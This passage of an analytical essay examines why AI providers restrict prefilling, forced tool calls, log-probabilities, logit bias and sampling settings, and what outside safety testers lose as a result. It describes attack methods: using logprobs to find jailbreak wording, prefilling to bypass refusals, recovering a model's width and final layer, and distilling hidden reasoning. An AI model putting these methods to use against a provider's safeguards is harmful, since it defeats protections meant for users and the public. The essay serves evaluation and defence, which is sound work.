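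Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also argues that distillation is a safety problem, because copied models approach the capabilities of the originals but reach users without equally strong safeguards. That argument is about what other companies' models might do. It would apply even if Claude's own refusals could not be weakened, so any protection the check gives those refusals is a side effect. The protection is also partial, because the check compares a conversation history with the thinking block that follows it and does not test more generally whether the earlier turns are genuine.

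It is less clear why customers can no longer force Opus 5.5 to call a tool. Anthropic gives no reason. The model always thinks before it answers, which fits badly with a requirement to call a tool immediately, so a technical explanation is at least as plausible as a safety motive.

Forcing a tool call resembles prefilling because the customer decides how the answer begins. If the deployer of the agent that tidies shared drives had forced it to call a deletion tool, the agent could not have objected in words. On Opus 5.5, it can reply that the folder contains invoices the company may need. The change therefore makes it easier for the model to refuse, whatever Anthropic's reason for it.

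### Classifiers and deeper training as alternatives

Hubinger's defence of prefilling relied on separate classifiers, and Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 give that approach some support. With its production classifiers on, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8, although without them it had been more susceptible to false histories. Much of this protection came from having Opus 4.8 answer whenever a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, which happened in more than half of the test conversations. These figures cover misuse attempts in general, not prefilling alone.

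A provider can update classifiers without retraining the model. In tests of malicious instructions hidden in web pages, Anthropic's existing safeguards cut successful attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% of attempts to 6.5%, and an updated set cut them to zero. In coding tests, however, the success rate was already below half a percent, and the safeguards barely changed it. Both tests used a different attack from prefilling.

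The main weakness of classifiers is their coverage. Fable 5's new ones look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of competing frontier models, but were not built to detect an agent deleting the wrong folder. They also block some legitimate requests. 许 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the distillation classifiers, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in a million. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by classifiers this accurate. Because every customer's traffic goes through the same classifiers, a text that gets past them once may get past them for everyone.

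Deeper training applies to every subject, and it is the only one of these measures that still applies when the model is given a false history or takes over work from another agent. However, a provider has to achieve it again with each new model, and the results for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 show that it can weaken. An API that rejects unfinished answers does so regardless of how well the latest model was trained.

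Evidence from Llama suggests that the extra training is not yet good enough to make a ban on prefilling unnecessary. After that training, 4.5% of answers were still harmful when Qi and colleagues supplied the first 40 tokens, whereas almost none would be harmful if the model began its own answers. A provider could reasonably allow prefilling again for a model whose rate stayed near zero however many tokens were supplied, but it would have to measure this for each release. Until then, a ban removes the stronger form of the attack with little disruption, since most customers can replace what they used prefilling for.

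## What log-probabilities reveal and why providers withhold them

Unlike changing the temperature or prefilling, returning logprobs does not change the model's answers. The server samples from the same probabilities whether or not it reports them, so the harmful-output rate and the correlation between copies stay the same for ordinary customers. However, the recipient can learn from logprobs about answers the model could have given but didn't. A determined user can use this information to find harmful outputs or to copy the model.

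### What a refusal hides

One refusal does little to show a customer how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request. A model that would comply once in 10 attempts still refuses 90% of the time, and one that would comply once in 10 million almost always refuses. The logprob of a compliant first token separates the two cases immediately, at −2.3 for the first and −16.1 for the second.

Repeated sampling can replace logprobs only for fairly common outcomes. If the model complies once in 10 attempts on average, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million refusals in a row.

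Logprobs are most useful to an attacker who is comparing requests. If new wording raises the chance of compliance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, the model will still refuse 1,000 attempts in a row 99% of the time. The attacker will usually see no progress in the text, but the logprob of compliance rises from −16.1 to −11.5. Limits on repeated requests then protect less, because the attacker learns more from each request.

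An input found in this way is dangerous for every copy of the model that receives it. When a harmful act depends on one token, as in the choice between "keep" and "delete", the token's probability is p_X in the correlation formula. An attacker could use logprobs to find inputs on which many agents would fail together, although a deployer with logprobs could find those inputs first.

Log-probabilities only partly show whether a model will give a harmful answer. OpenAI returns them for at most 20 alternatives at each position, and a token with a chance of 1 in 10 million may not be among them. The customer then learns only that the token is no more likely than the last one on the list. Even after a compliant first token, the model can still refuse a few words later.

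A reasoning model's logprobs for an answer depend on the thinking that came before it. Suppose an agent's thinking leads to "keep" nine times in ten and to "delete" one time in ten. After either conclusion the answer is nearly certain, so a single request shows a probability close to 100% for that action. The customer would need many requests to discover the 10% risk of deletion.

Researchers have used log-probabilities to raise the rate of harmful outputs. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) reports a harmfulness score of 4.19 out of 5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro using only the five most likely tokens, and *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes GPT-4o in its tests. The score of 4.19 is probably too high because it came from a language model acting as judge, and Wang, Hu and Wagner warn that such scores often count mere agreement to help, or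 even gibberish, as harm.

### Why the scores reveal the model's width

Logprobs can also disclose how the model is built. Just before it computes the logits, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list, d, is the model's hidden width. A final layer of weights then turns the hidden state h into one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

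z = W h

Here z is the list of logits and W is a table of weights with v rows and d columns. The width d is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size v. The first LLaMA models, for instance, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

In a toy model with a width of 1, for example, the hidden state is a single number h. Suppose the weights are 2 for "keep", 1 for "move" and 0 for "delete". When h is 1, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the shared-drive example. When h is 2, they are 4, 2 and 0. For any input, the gap between "keep" and "move" equals the gap between "move" and "delete". The logits are always multiples of (2, 1, 0), so they lie on one line in the three-dimensional space of possible values.

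Converting the logits to logprobs subtracts the same constant from all three, so the gaps between them stay equal. The logprobs are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 in the first case and −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14 in the second. Someone who has noticed the rule and sees only the logprobs for "keep" and "move" can calculate the one for "delete".

In a real model, the logits lie in a space of at most d dimensions instead of on a line. If an outsider collects the complete logits from n requests as the columns of a table L, and H holds the hidden states that produced them, then L = W H, so L has at most d independent columns. Normally the first d outputs are independent and every later one is a linear combination of them, so the outsider can find the width d by counting the independent outputs. Rounding blurs the cutoff slightly, but it is usually still easy to see.

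The width is a clue to the model's total size, which providers often keep secret. The collected outputs also determine the final layer up to an unknown d-by-d transformation, which collecting more outputs cannot remove. They also identify the model, because two different models almost never share the same output space.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

Two groups published this finding at about the same time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first checked their method on six open models. For five of them, the estimated width was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions. They then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

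| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. Where the table gives an estimate, the researchers chose not to recover the layer, to protect the weights. They deleted the data they had collected.

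In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did publish an estimated width for another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities for under $1,000. The outputs stopped adding new dimensions between 4,600 and 4,650. They treat this as an upper limit on the width, since faulty outputs can only raise the count. Model widths are usually powers of two, so they put the true value at 4,096. The guess is reasonable, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, though the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of them for each token.

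Neither group came close to copying a whole model. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer would hold about 410 million parameters, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had extracted. Their result was a warning about API design, because two options that looked harmless had together exposed part of a commercial model.

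Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should leave the leak open, because customers could use the fingerprint to check that a provider is serving the model it advertises. If the probabilities changed but the output space did not, the provider might have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A deployer with a thousand agents has good reason to want this check, because an unannounced update changes all of them at once.

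### How restrictions raised the cost

Logprobs and logit bias both looked like harmless options. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but a customer could use logit bias to bring other tokens onto the list. With enough requests, the customer could collect scores for the entire vocabulary.

OpenAI had already blocked a similar combination in 2023, when it stopped letting customers request logprobs for the words of their own prompt. In early March 2024, customers noticed that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer altered the logprobs returned, as a user reports in *Logit_bias does not work now*. A technical note, *llm api probs*, confirms that OpenAI now calculates logprobs before it applies any bias.

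This was a narrower fix than withdrawing either option. OpenAI also lengthened the list from 5 tokens to 20 at about the same time, according to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. But the fix blocked some harmless uses. The same user could no longer use large biases to see the probabilities of a few chosen answers.

Withholding logprobs does not fully hide them if users can still set logit bias. The bias needed to make one token overtake another reveals the gap between their scores, so a user can work out the logprobs from ordinary text output over many requests. Carlini and colleagues found their attack about ten times cheaper when both logprobs and logit bias were available. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $500 with logprobs and $16,000 with an older method that did not use them. The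 higher price would deter a student but not a rival company. The mapping also has to be done only once per model, and anyone with the resulting map can then recover further outputs much more cheaply.

Removing logit bias would be more effective, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that worked without it. OpenAI still offers it on supported models. Developers use it to keep unwanted words out of an answer, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that a list of banned tokens could do this without exposing the scores. Such a list would not settle every safety concern, because a customer who can ban words still has some of the control over an answer's opening that prefilling gave.

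Carlini and colleagues also warned that users might be able to recover the scores through a series of requests if they can freely adjust temperature and top-k. Fixing the sampling settings would prevent this, which may be another reason for providers to fix them. Truncation also hides some of the information, because sampled text can't show how improbable a removed token was.

Providers could also add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful to everyone, or disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by padding it with meaningless extra dimensions, which were too weak to affect its predictions noticeably.

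### What probabilities add to copied text

A rival can imitate a model without recovering any of its weights. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. When the student sees only text, training at each position rewards it for giving a high probability to the one token the teacher happened to draw:

loss from text = −ln q_token

Here q_token is the student's probability for that token. With the teacher's full probabilities p_i, the student can learn from every token at once:

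loss from probabilities = −Σ p_i × ln q_i

Averaged over many draws, the first loss equals the second, so text eventually provides the same training signal, with more noise. In the shared-drive example, one answer shows that the teacher chose "keep", while the probabilities show that it assigned 66.5% to "keep", 24.5% to "move" and 9.0% to "delete". Estimating the probability of "delete" from text to within one percentage point would take about 3,100 answers to the same request.

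That comparison overstates the advantage, because a student learns from millions of different positions and can generalise between them. Probabilities are also awkward to use when the two models divide text into different tokens. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, mentions access to a teacher's probabilities only as part of authorised distillation. According to the brief, unauthorised distillers often have only the model's outputs, and none of the methods it lists for them relies on logprobs.

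Unauthorised distillers have worked from text outputs on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's API doesn't appear to return log-probabilities, so withholding them did not prevent this distillation.

The distillers mainly target the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active since July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into repeating reasoning the API normally hides. Anthropic compared student models trained on full reasoning with those trained on summaries and found that the gain from full reasoning can be large. No comparable measurement shows how much logprobs would add to training on text alone.

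Providers have therefore concentrated on protecting reasoning. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new defences had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. A month later OpenAI published its own results, which O'Shei (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

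### Safety or commercial secrecy

The safety argument against distillation is that copies can easily lack the original's safeguards. A distiller chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. The distiller also runs the copy on its own servers, where the original provider's classifiers and account bans don't apply. Anthropic lists this first among its reasons for opposing distillation, citing biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also treats it as a safety problem.

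The argument is sound but incomplete, because how much harm a restriction prevents depends on what the copier would have done otherwise. If a company could build an equally capable model without distillation a few months later, blocking distillation only delays the danger. The copier might also add safeguards of its own.

Providers have commercial reasons to withhold log-probabilities too. In its February post, Anthropic also complained that distillation gives competitors its capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) emphasizes proprietary capabilities and American technological leadership. Carlini and colleagues note that the GPT-4 report gave both competition and safety as reasons for keeping the model's design secret.

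According to 许, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. This loss does not show which motive is stronger, because a company can also profit in the long run by refusing to serve customers who are building a rival product.

The record contains almost no stated reason for withholding logprobs specifically. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether their absence was a bug. The reply said it was intended for the 3.X models but gave no reason. The agencies' advisory doesn't mention logprobs in its three immediate recommendations, which are to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the responses sent to suspected distillers, and share intelligence between companies. Altering responses is more drastic than withholding logprobs, because a wrongly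 suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

The evidence supports a modest safety case for withholding logprobs, based more on preventing misuse than on preventing copying. Logprobs let an attacker directly measure progress towards a harmful answer, whereas developers have distilled models successfully without them. Providers more plausibly withhold logprobs to keep the model's design secret than to prevent dangerous copies, because part of that design is the only thing logprobs have been shown to expose.

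Withholding information also has a safety drawback. O'Shei objects that customers pay for hidden reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent goes astray, preferably before it does something destructive. Logprobs can provide a similar warning when the model does not reason first. A deployer who saw that the model gave "delete" a 9% probability could have the agent stop and ask a person, even though it had chosen "keep" that time.

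A provider could preserve much of that benefit by reporting only probabilities above a threshold such as 1%. The deployer would still see the 9% risk, but an attacker whose rewording raised the chance of compliance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 would not see the increase. A threshold would protect much less against distillation, because a student model learns mostly from the likely tokens, so a provider worried mainly about rivals copying its model has a reason to withhold logprobs altogether.

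## What outside testers lose when these controls are closed

The settings that providers have closed are also useful for measuring how models behave. Without them, researchers, auditors and deployers can only send requests, read the answers and count the harmful ones. This works well for common harms, but measuring rare ones takes an enormous number of samples.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws N samples and none is harmful. If the true harmful-output rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. The tester can rule out any rate that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, this gives, with 95% confidence:

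p < 3 / N

Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean samples, by the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes this as a rule of thumb from emergency medicine. At 500 tokens per answer, the samples would total 1.5 billion tokens and cost $18,000. That uses the price of $12 per million output tokens that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) assumed for GPT-4.1. If one sample is harmful, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

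Much smaller tests are enough for common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at the same level of confidence. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is therefore large enough for that test. But 520 clean answers barely distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000, because the first model would produce that result 77% as often as the second.

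A tester who draws one sample for each of three million inputs and finds no harmful output can put a limit only on the average rate of harm. The tester can't tell whether every input carries the same tiny risk or whether one input in a million makes every copy of the model fail together. To distinguish these cases, the tester needs the probability of harm for each input.

### What one pass can measure

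A tester who knows exactly which output to look for can use logprobs to calculate its probability directly. The model processes the input and that output together and computes the probability of each output token in a single pass. The sum of the output tokens' logprobs is the log-probability of the whole output.

For example, the agent that tidies shared drives might delete a folder by writing a particular four-token command. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4, each given the ones before it, their logprobs add up to −13.8, so the command's probability is one in a million. A tester who relied on samples would need a million attempts on average to see it once.

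This calculation requires an API that scores text the customer supplies, which OpenAI's no longer does. A tester could still score the output one token at a time by prefilling the earlier tokens, but only if the API allowed prefilling and the next token was among the alternatives it returned.

The result is also only a lower limit on the probability of harm. The agent could delete the same folder with a different command, and a dangerous explanation can be worded in many ways. If 1,000 commands had the same effect and each had a probability of one in a million, the total probability would be one in 1,000.

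With a reasoning model, the tester must also account for the hidden thinking r behind an answer a:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The sum runs over every possible chain of thinking, so in practice the tester has to sample chains and average the results. If only one chain in a million leads the agent towards deletion, the tester again needs millions of samples. Logprobs are therefore most useful for models that answer without thinking, or for testers who can also see and control the thinking.

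### From small models to Claude

Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs without sampling millions of times. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with models of one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. They estimated how often a model under greedy decoding would produce a particular token when given random inputs, such as strings of English words. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the tokens' true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

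One of their two approaches was importance sampling. The tester deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause the event, then gives each one less weight to correct for having favoured it:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ h_i × p_i / q_i

Here h_i is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, p_i is the input's probability in ordinary use, and q_i is its probability under the altered selection. If 100 of 1,000 selected inputs cause the event, and each is 100,000 times less likely in ordinary use than under the altered selection, the estimate is one in a million.

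The other approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the values at which the model would output the target token. Both approaches beat plain sampling. Importance sampling generally did best, but it can return an estimate of zero when its search finds no input that causes the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed this weakness on similarly small models. They also found that the best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to overestimate, which is the safer error when the harm is catastrophic.

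Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved to commercial models and a more practical question. A developer can test perhaps 1,000 queries before release, while customers will send millions. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a specified behaviour, even if it never did so during the test. They then forecast three quantities for a larger set of n queries:

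- the worst-query risk, which is the highest probability of the behaviour on any one query
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers every query once, or 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

The forecasts rest on a regularity in the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. In the tail, it approximately follows a power law:

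−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest-scoring test queries, after taking logarithms. Suppose Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. The left-hand side then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, Q reaches 0.2% at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would thus have predicted a query far more dangerous than any in the test.

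In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, mostly by computing the probability of one specified harmful answer in a single pass. They used the tail method to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from as few as 100. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

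The researchers also sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times per query and counted answers that contained a telling keyword, to check that the result did not depend on exact wording. For the worst query, the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, these probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling, so the check does not cover the rarest harms. The method also worked for misaligned choices, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions under many system prompts.

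All of these forecasts assume that customers will send the same kinds of queries as the tester. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion customer prompts will contain about a hundred. If those prompts belong to a kind that is missing from the test, a line fitted to the other prompts can't be used to forecast them.

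They applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models to make such forecasts more accurate, which only someone who controls the weights can do. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

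### Later methods and the access they need

Other recent work estimates the probability that a model will respond harmfully, in any wording, to one fixed input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a single answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

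To reduce the number of samples needed, researchers built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, sampled from that version, and reweighted the answers to estimate how often the original would produce harmful output. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one paraphrase raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who has measured the risk for one wording therefore knows little about the risk for others.

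In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the weights themselves to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. The rarest events involved the presence of particular tokens, and most harms that worry providers are harder to define than the events in the study. The models were also small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

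*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers without changing the model. The method pauses many answers partway through, groups similar ones, and generates more continuations from the groups that seem closer to harm. It then weights the results so that the estimate is correct on average. On a hosted model, a customer would need prefilling to continue these partial answers.

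Prefilling alone might not make this method worthwhile. In one test on a small story-writing model, the method needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling when it grouped answers only by how harmful the text already looked, and about half as many when it first grouped them by the model's internal state.

| Study | Largest models tested | Access needed | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
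| Wu and Hilton | 4 layers | Weights | Better estimates for the same number of runs |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Logprobs for supplied text, or many samples per query | Forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries |
| Angell and colleagues | 8 to 14 billion parameters | Weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | 2.6 billion parameters | Weights | Over 800 times less computing on average for the rarest events |
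| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Continuing partial answers, and internal states for best results | About 2 times fewer samples in the best story test |

Outsiders can't fully use any of these methods on current Claude models because the API offers neither logprobs nor prefilling. Angell and colleagues suggest that a version of their method might work with just those two controls, but they leave it to future work. They also give a formula for extending the method to reasoning models, but they have not tested the formula.

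### Testing recovery from a bad start

Prefilling lets testers see what a model does after its answer has already gone wrong. If a model opens with a particular harmful phrase once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about a million samples to observe 100 continuations of that phrase, but only 100 samples if they can prefill it.

Prefilling and logprobs are more useful together. Suppose a tester finds from logprobs that a model begins its response with a particular opening one time in 10,000, then prefills that opening 300 times and gets only harmless continuations. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that harm follows that opening less than 1% of the time. The risk of harm through that opening is then below one in a million, a limit that would take three million harmless responses to establish by ordinary sampling. The tester would have to repeat this for other openings,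 but could start with the most probable ones.

Qi and colleagues could run their prefilling experiments because Llama's weights are public. Outsiders cannot repeat them on a hosted model if the provider blocks prefilling. They can still supply a false conversation history, but that tests whether the model recovers at the start of a new turn, not partway through an answer. The ban therefore protects the public from the attack but makes it harder for them to know whether the underlying weakness remains.

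### Checking which model an API serves

A safety test applies only to the version of the model that the tester measured, so the rate of harmful outputs may be different after an unannounced update.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a check that needs only a model's text output. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date. The test counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source agree more with each other than with answers from the other source, the two models probably differ.

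With 25 prompts and about ten samples for each, the test detected changes such as compressed weights or an added watermark 77.4% of the time in the median case. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each check. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. The test works at a temperature of 1, so providers' fixed settings do not prevent it.

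A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the service is faithful. A reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect this by searching for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate settings.

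Logprobs make it much cheaper to check frequently whether a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x", requested one token, and compared the average logprobs over time. In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, this method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at their assumed prices, compared with $146 for the text-based test.

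Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may have been false alarms. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute for logprob-based change detection that costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-based methods. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. If a small update raises one token's logit by 0.01, its probability at T = 1 rises only from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take more than 100,000 samples to detect. At T = 0.001, its probability rises to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough to detect the change.

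This method needs a temperature close to zero, so it fails on any API that fixes the temperature at 1. If the provider also withholds logprobs, outside testers can only compare ordinary text, which is more expensive and less sensitive.

### Logprobs as a warning for deployers

Deployers also lose the early warning that logprobs can give. One request with logprobs reveals the 9% chance of "delete" in the shared-drive example, but a deployer who can only sample at T = 1 needs 32 requests for a 95% chance of seeing that action at least once. Checking three copies for disagreement, as in the earlier example of the dangerous notice, works for close decisions but usually misses a risk this small.

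Deployers would have to compare a model's probabilities with actual results before relying on them, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

### Access for vetted evaluators

Providers could restore much of this ability through graded access, which gives vetted evaluators more control while ordinary customers keep the restricted API.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. It treats logprobs and weights as separate, stronger levels of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than this minimum. With weights and internal activations, auditors can mount stronger attacks, study how the model works and fine-tune it. Information about training and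 internal tests helps them decide where to look. The paper also discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards for such access, and calls for auditors to disclose how much access they had.

The later estimation methods support that case, since those with the largest gains all require weights. But an evaluator could still do a lot without weights if the provider offered a private service that accepts an input and a proposed answer and returns the probability of the whole answer. Together with prefilling and a free choice of temperature, this service would allow the single-pass measurements by Jones and colleagues, the recovery tests and the cheaper identity checks. Returning one probability for the whole answer would also expose less of the model's design than returning a separate score for every token.

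The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to give independent outside evaluators adequate access to models that pose systemic risk, with some exceptions. The code is voluntary, and "adequate" can be interpreted in different ways. A provider can follow the code without offering logprobs or prefilling to the public.

Some evaluators already get more access than ordinary customers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, ran its sabotage tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5. It found a weakness that tests with clean histories would have missed, but it could look for that weakness before release only because Anthropic cooperated.

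Providers can reply that they don't need outside testers because they can run all these measurements themselves. They are better equipped to do so. Eight of the ten researchers on the forecasting study worked at Anthropic, and the team used probabilities that Anthropic's API does not return. Providers can also see a model's hidden thinking and use methods that require its weights.

Nobody outside the provider can check the results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% means little without the number of samples. Zero harmful outputs in 30 independent samples rules out only rates above about 10%, while zero in three million rules out rates above one in a million. The counts that developers do publish are hard to compare. In the paper's examples, OpenAI reported repeated runs of one task, Anthropic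 counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task.

Publishing the counts would help, but outsiders would still have to trust the provider's choice of inputs, settings and judge. The provider also has a commercial interest in reporting low counts. Letting even a few independent evaluators repeat some of the measurements would make errors and selective reporting much easier to catch, especially if the provider did not choose the evaluators or the inputs.

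Evaluators would also need to confirm that their special access gives them the same model that customers use. The test by Gao and colleagues can check this by comparing only the text from the two services at the same settings, although it might miss a small difference.

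## Open-weight models, where users choose every setting

None of these restrictions applies to an open-weight model, because its users run the sampling code and choose every setting themselves. They can also leave out the developer's classifiers, so the model's own training is the only protection that comes with the weights.

But the user who downloads the weights is often a company. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the files of another large Chinese model at 865 to 893 GB, depending on the version. Few people own a machine that can run either model, so many users presumably rely on a host, a provider that serves a model another company developed. The host decides which settings its customers can change.

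### One model under several sets of rules

Moonshot AI fixes Kimi K2.6's sampling settings on its own API, but users who run the published weights can choose their own. According to the API reference page, *模型参数参考*, the model runs at a temperature of 1.0 when it thinks and 0.6 when it doesn't, with a top-p of 0.95, and the API returns an error for any other value. *Kimi K2.6*, the page for the downloadable weights, lists the same values as recommendations.

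DeepSeek does much the same. In thinking mode, its API accepts a temperature setting but ignores it so that existing software keeps working, according to DeepSeek's guide *Thinking Mode*. The API also sets top-p for V4 Pro in that mode, according to *思考模式*, a later Chinese version of the guide. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces the settings DeepSeek recommends to people who run the model themselves, which match the API's. Other hosts can choose differently. EmpirioLabs, for example, lets customers adjust Kimi K2.6's settings freely.

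| Model and route | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on Moonshot's API | Fixed at 1.0 with thinking, 0.6 without | Fixed at 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.6 on EmpirioLabs | 0 to 1.99, default 0.7 | 0 to 1, default 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 on the user's hardware | Any; 1.0 or 0.6 recommended | Any; 0.95 recommended |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's API, with thinking | User's value ignored | 0.95 with tools, 1.0 without |
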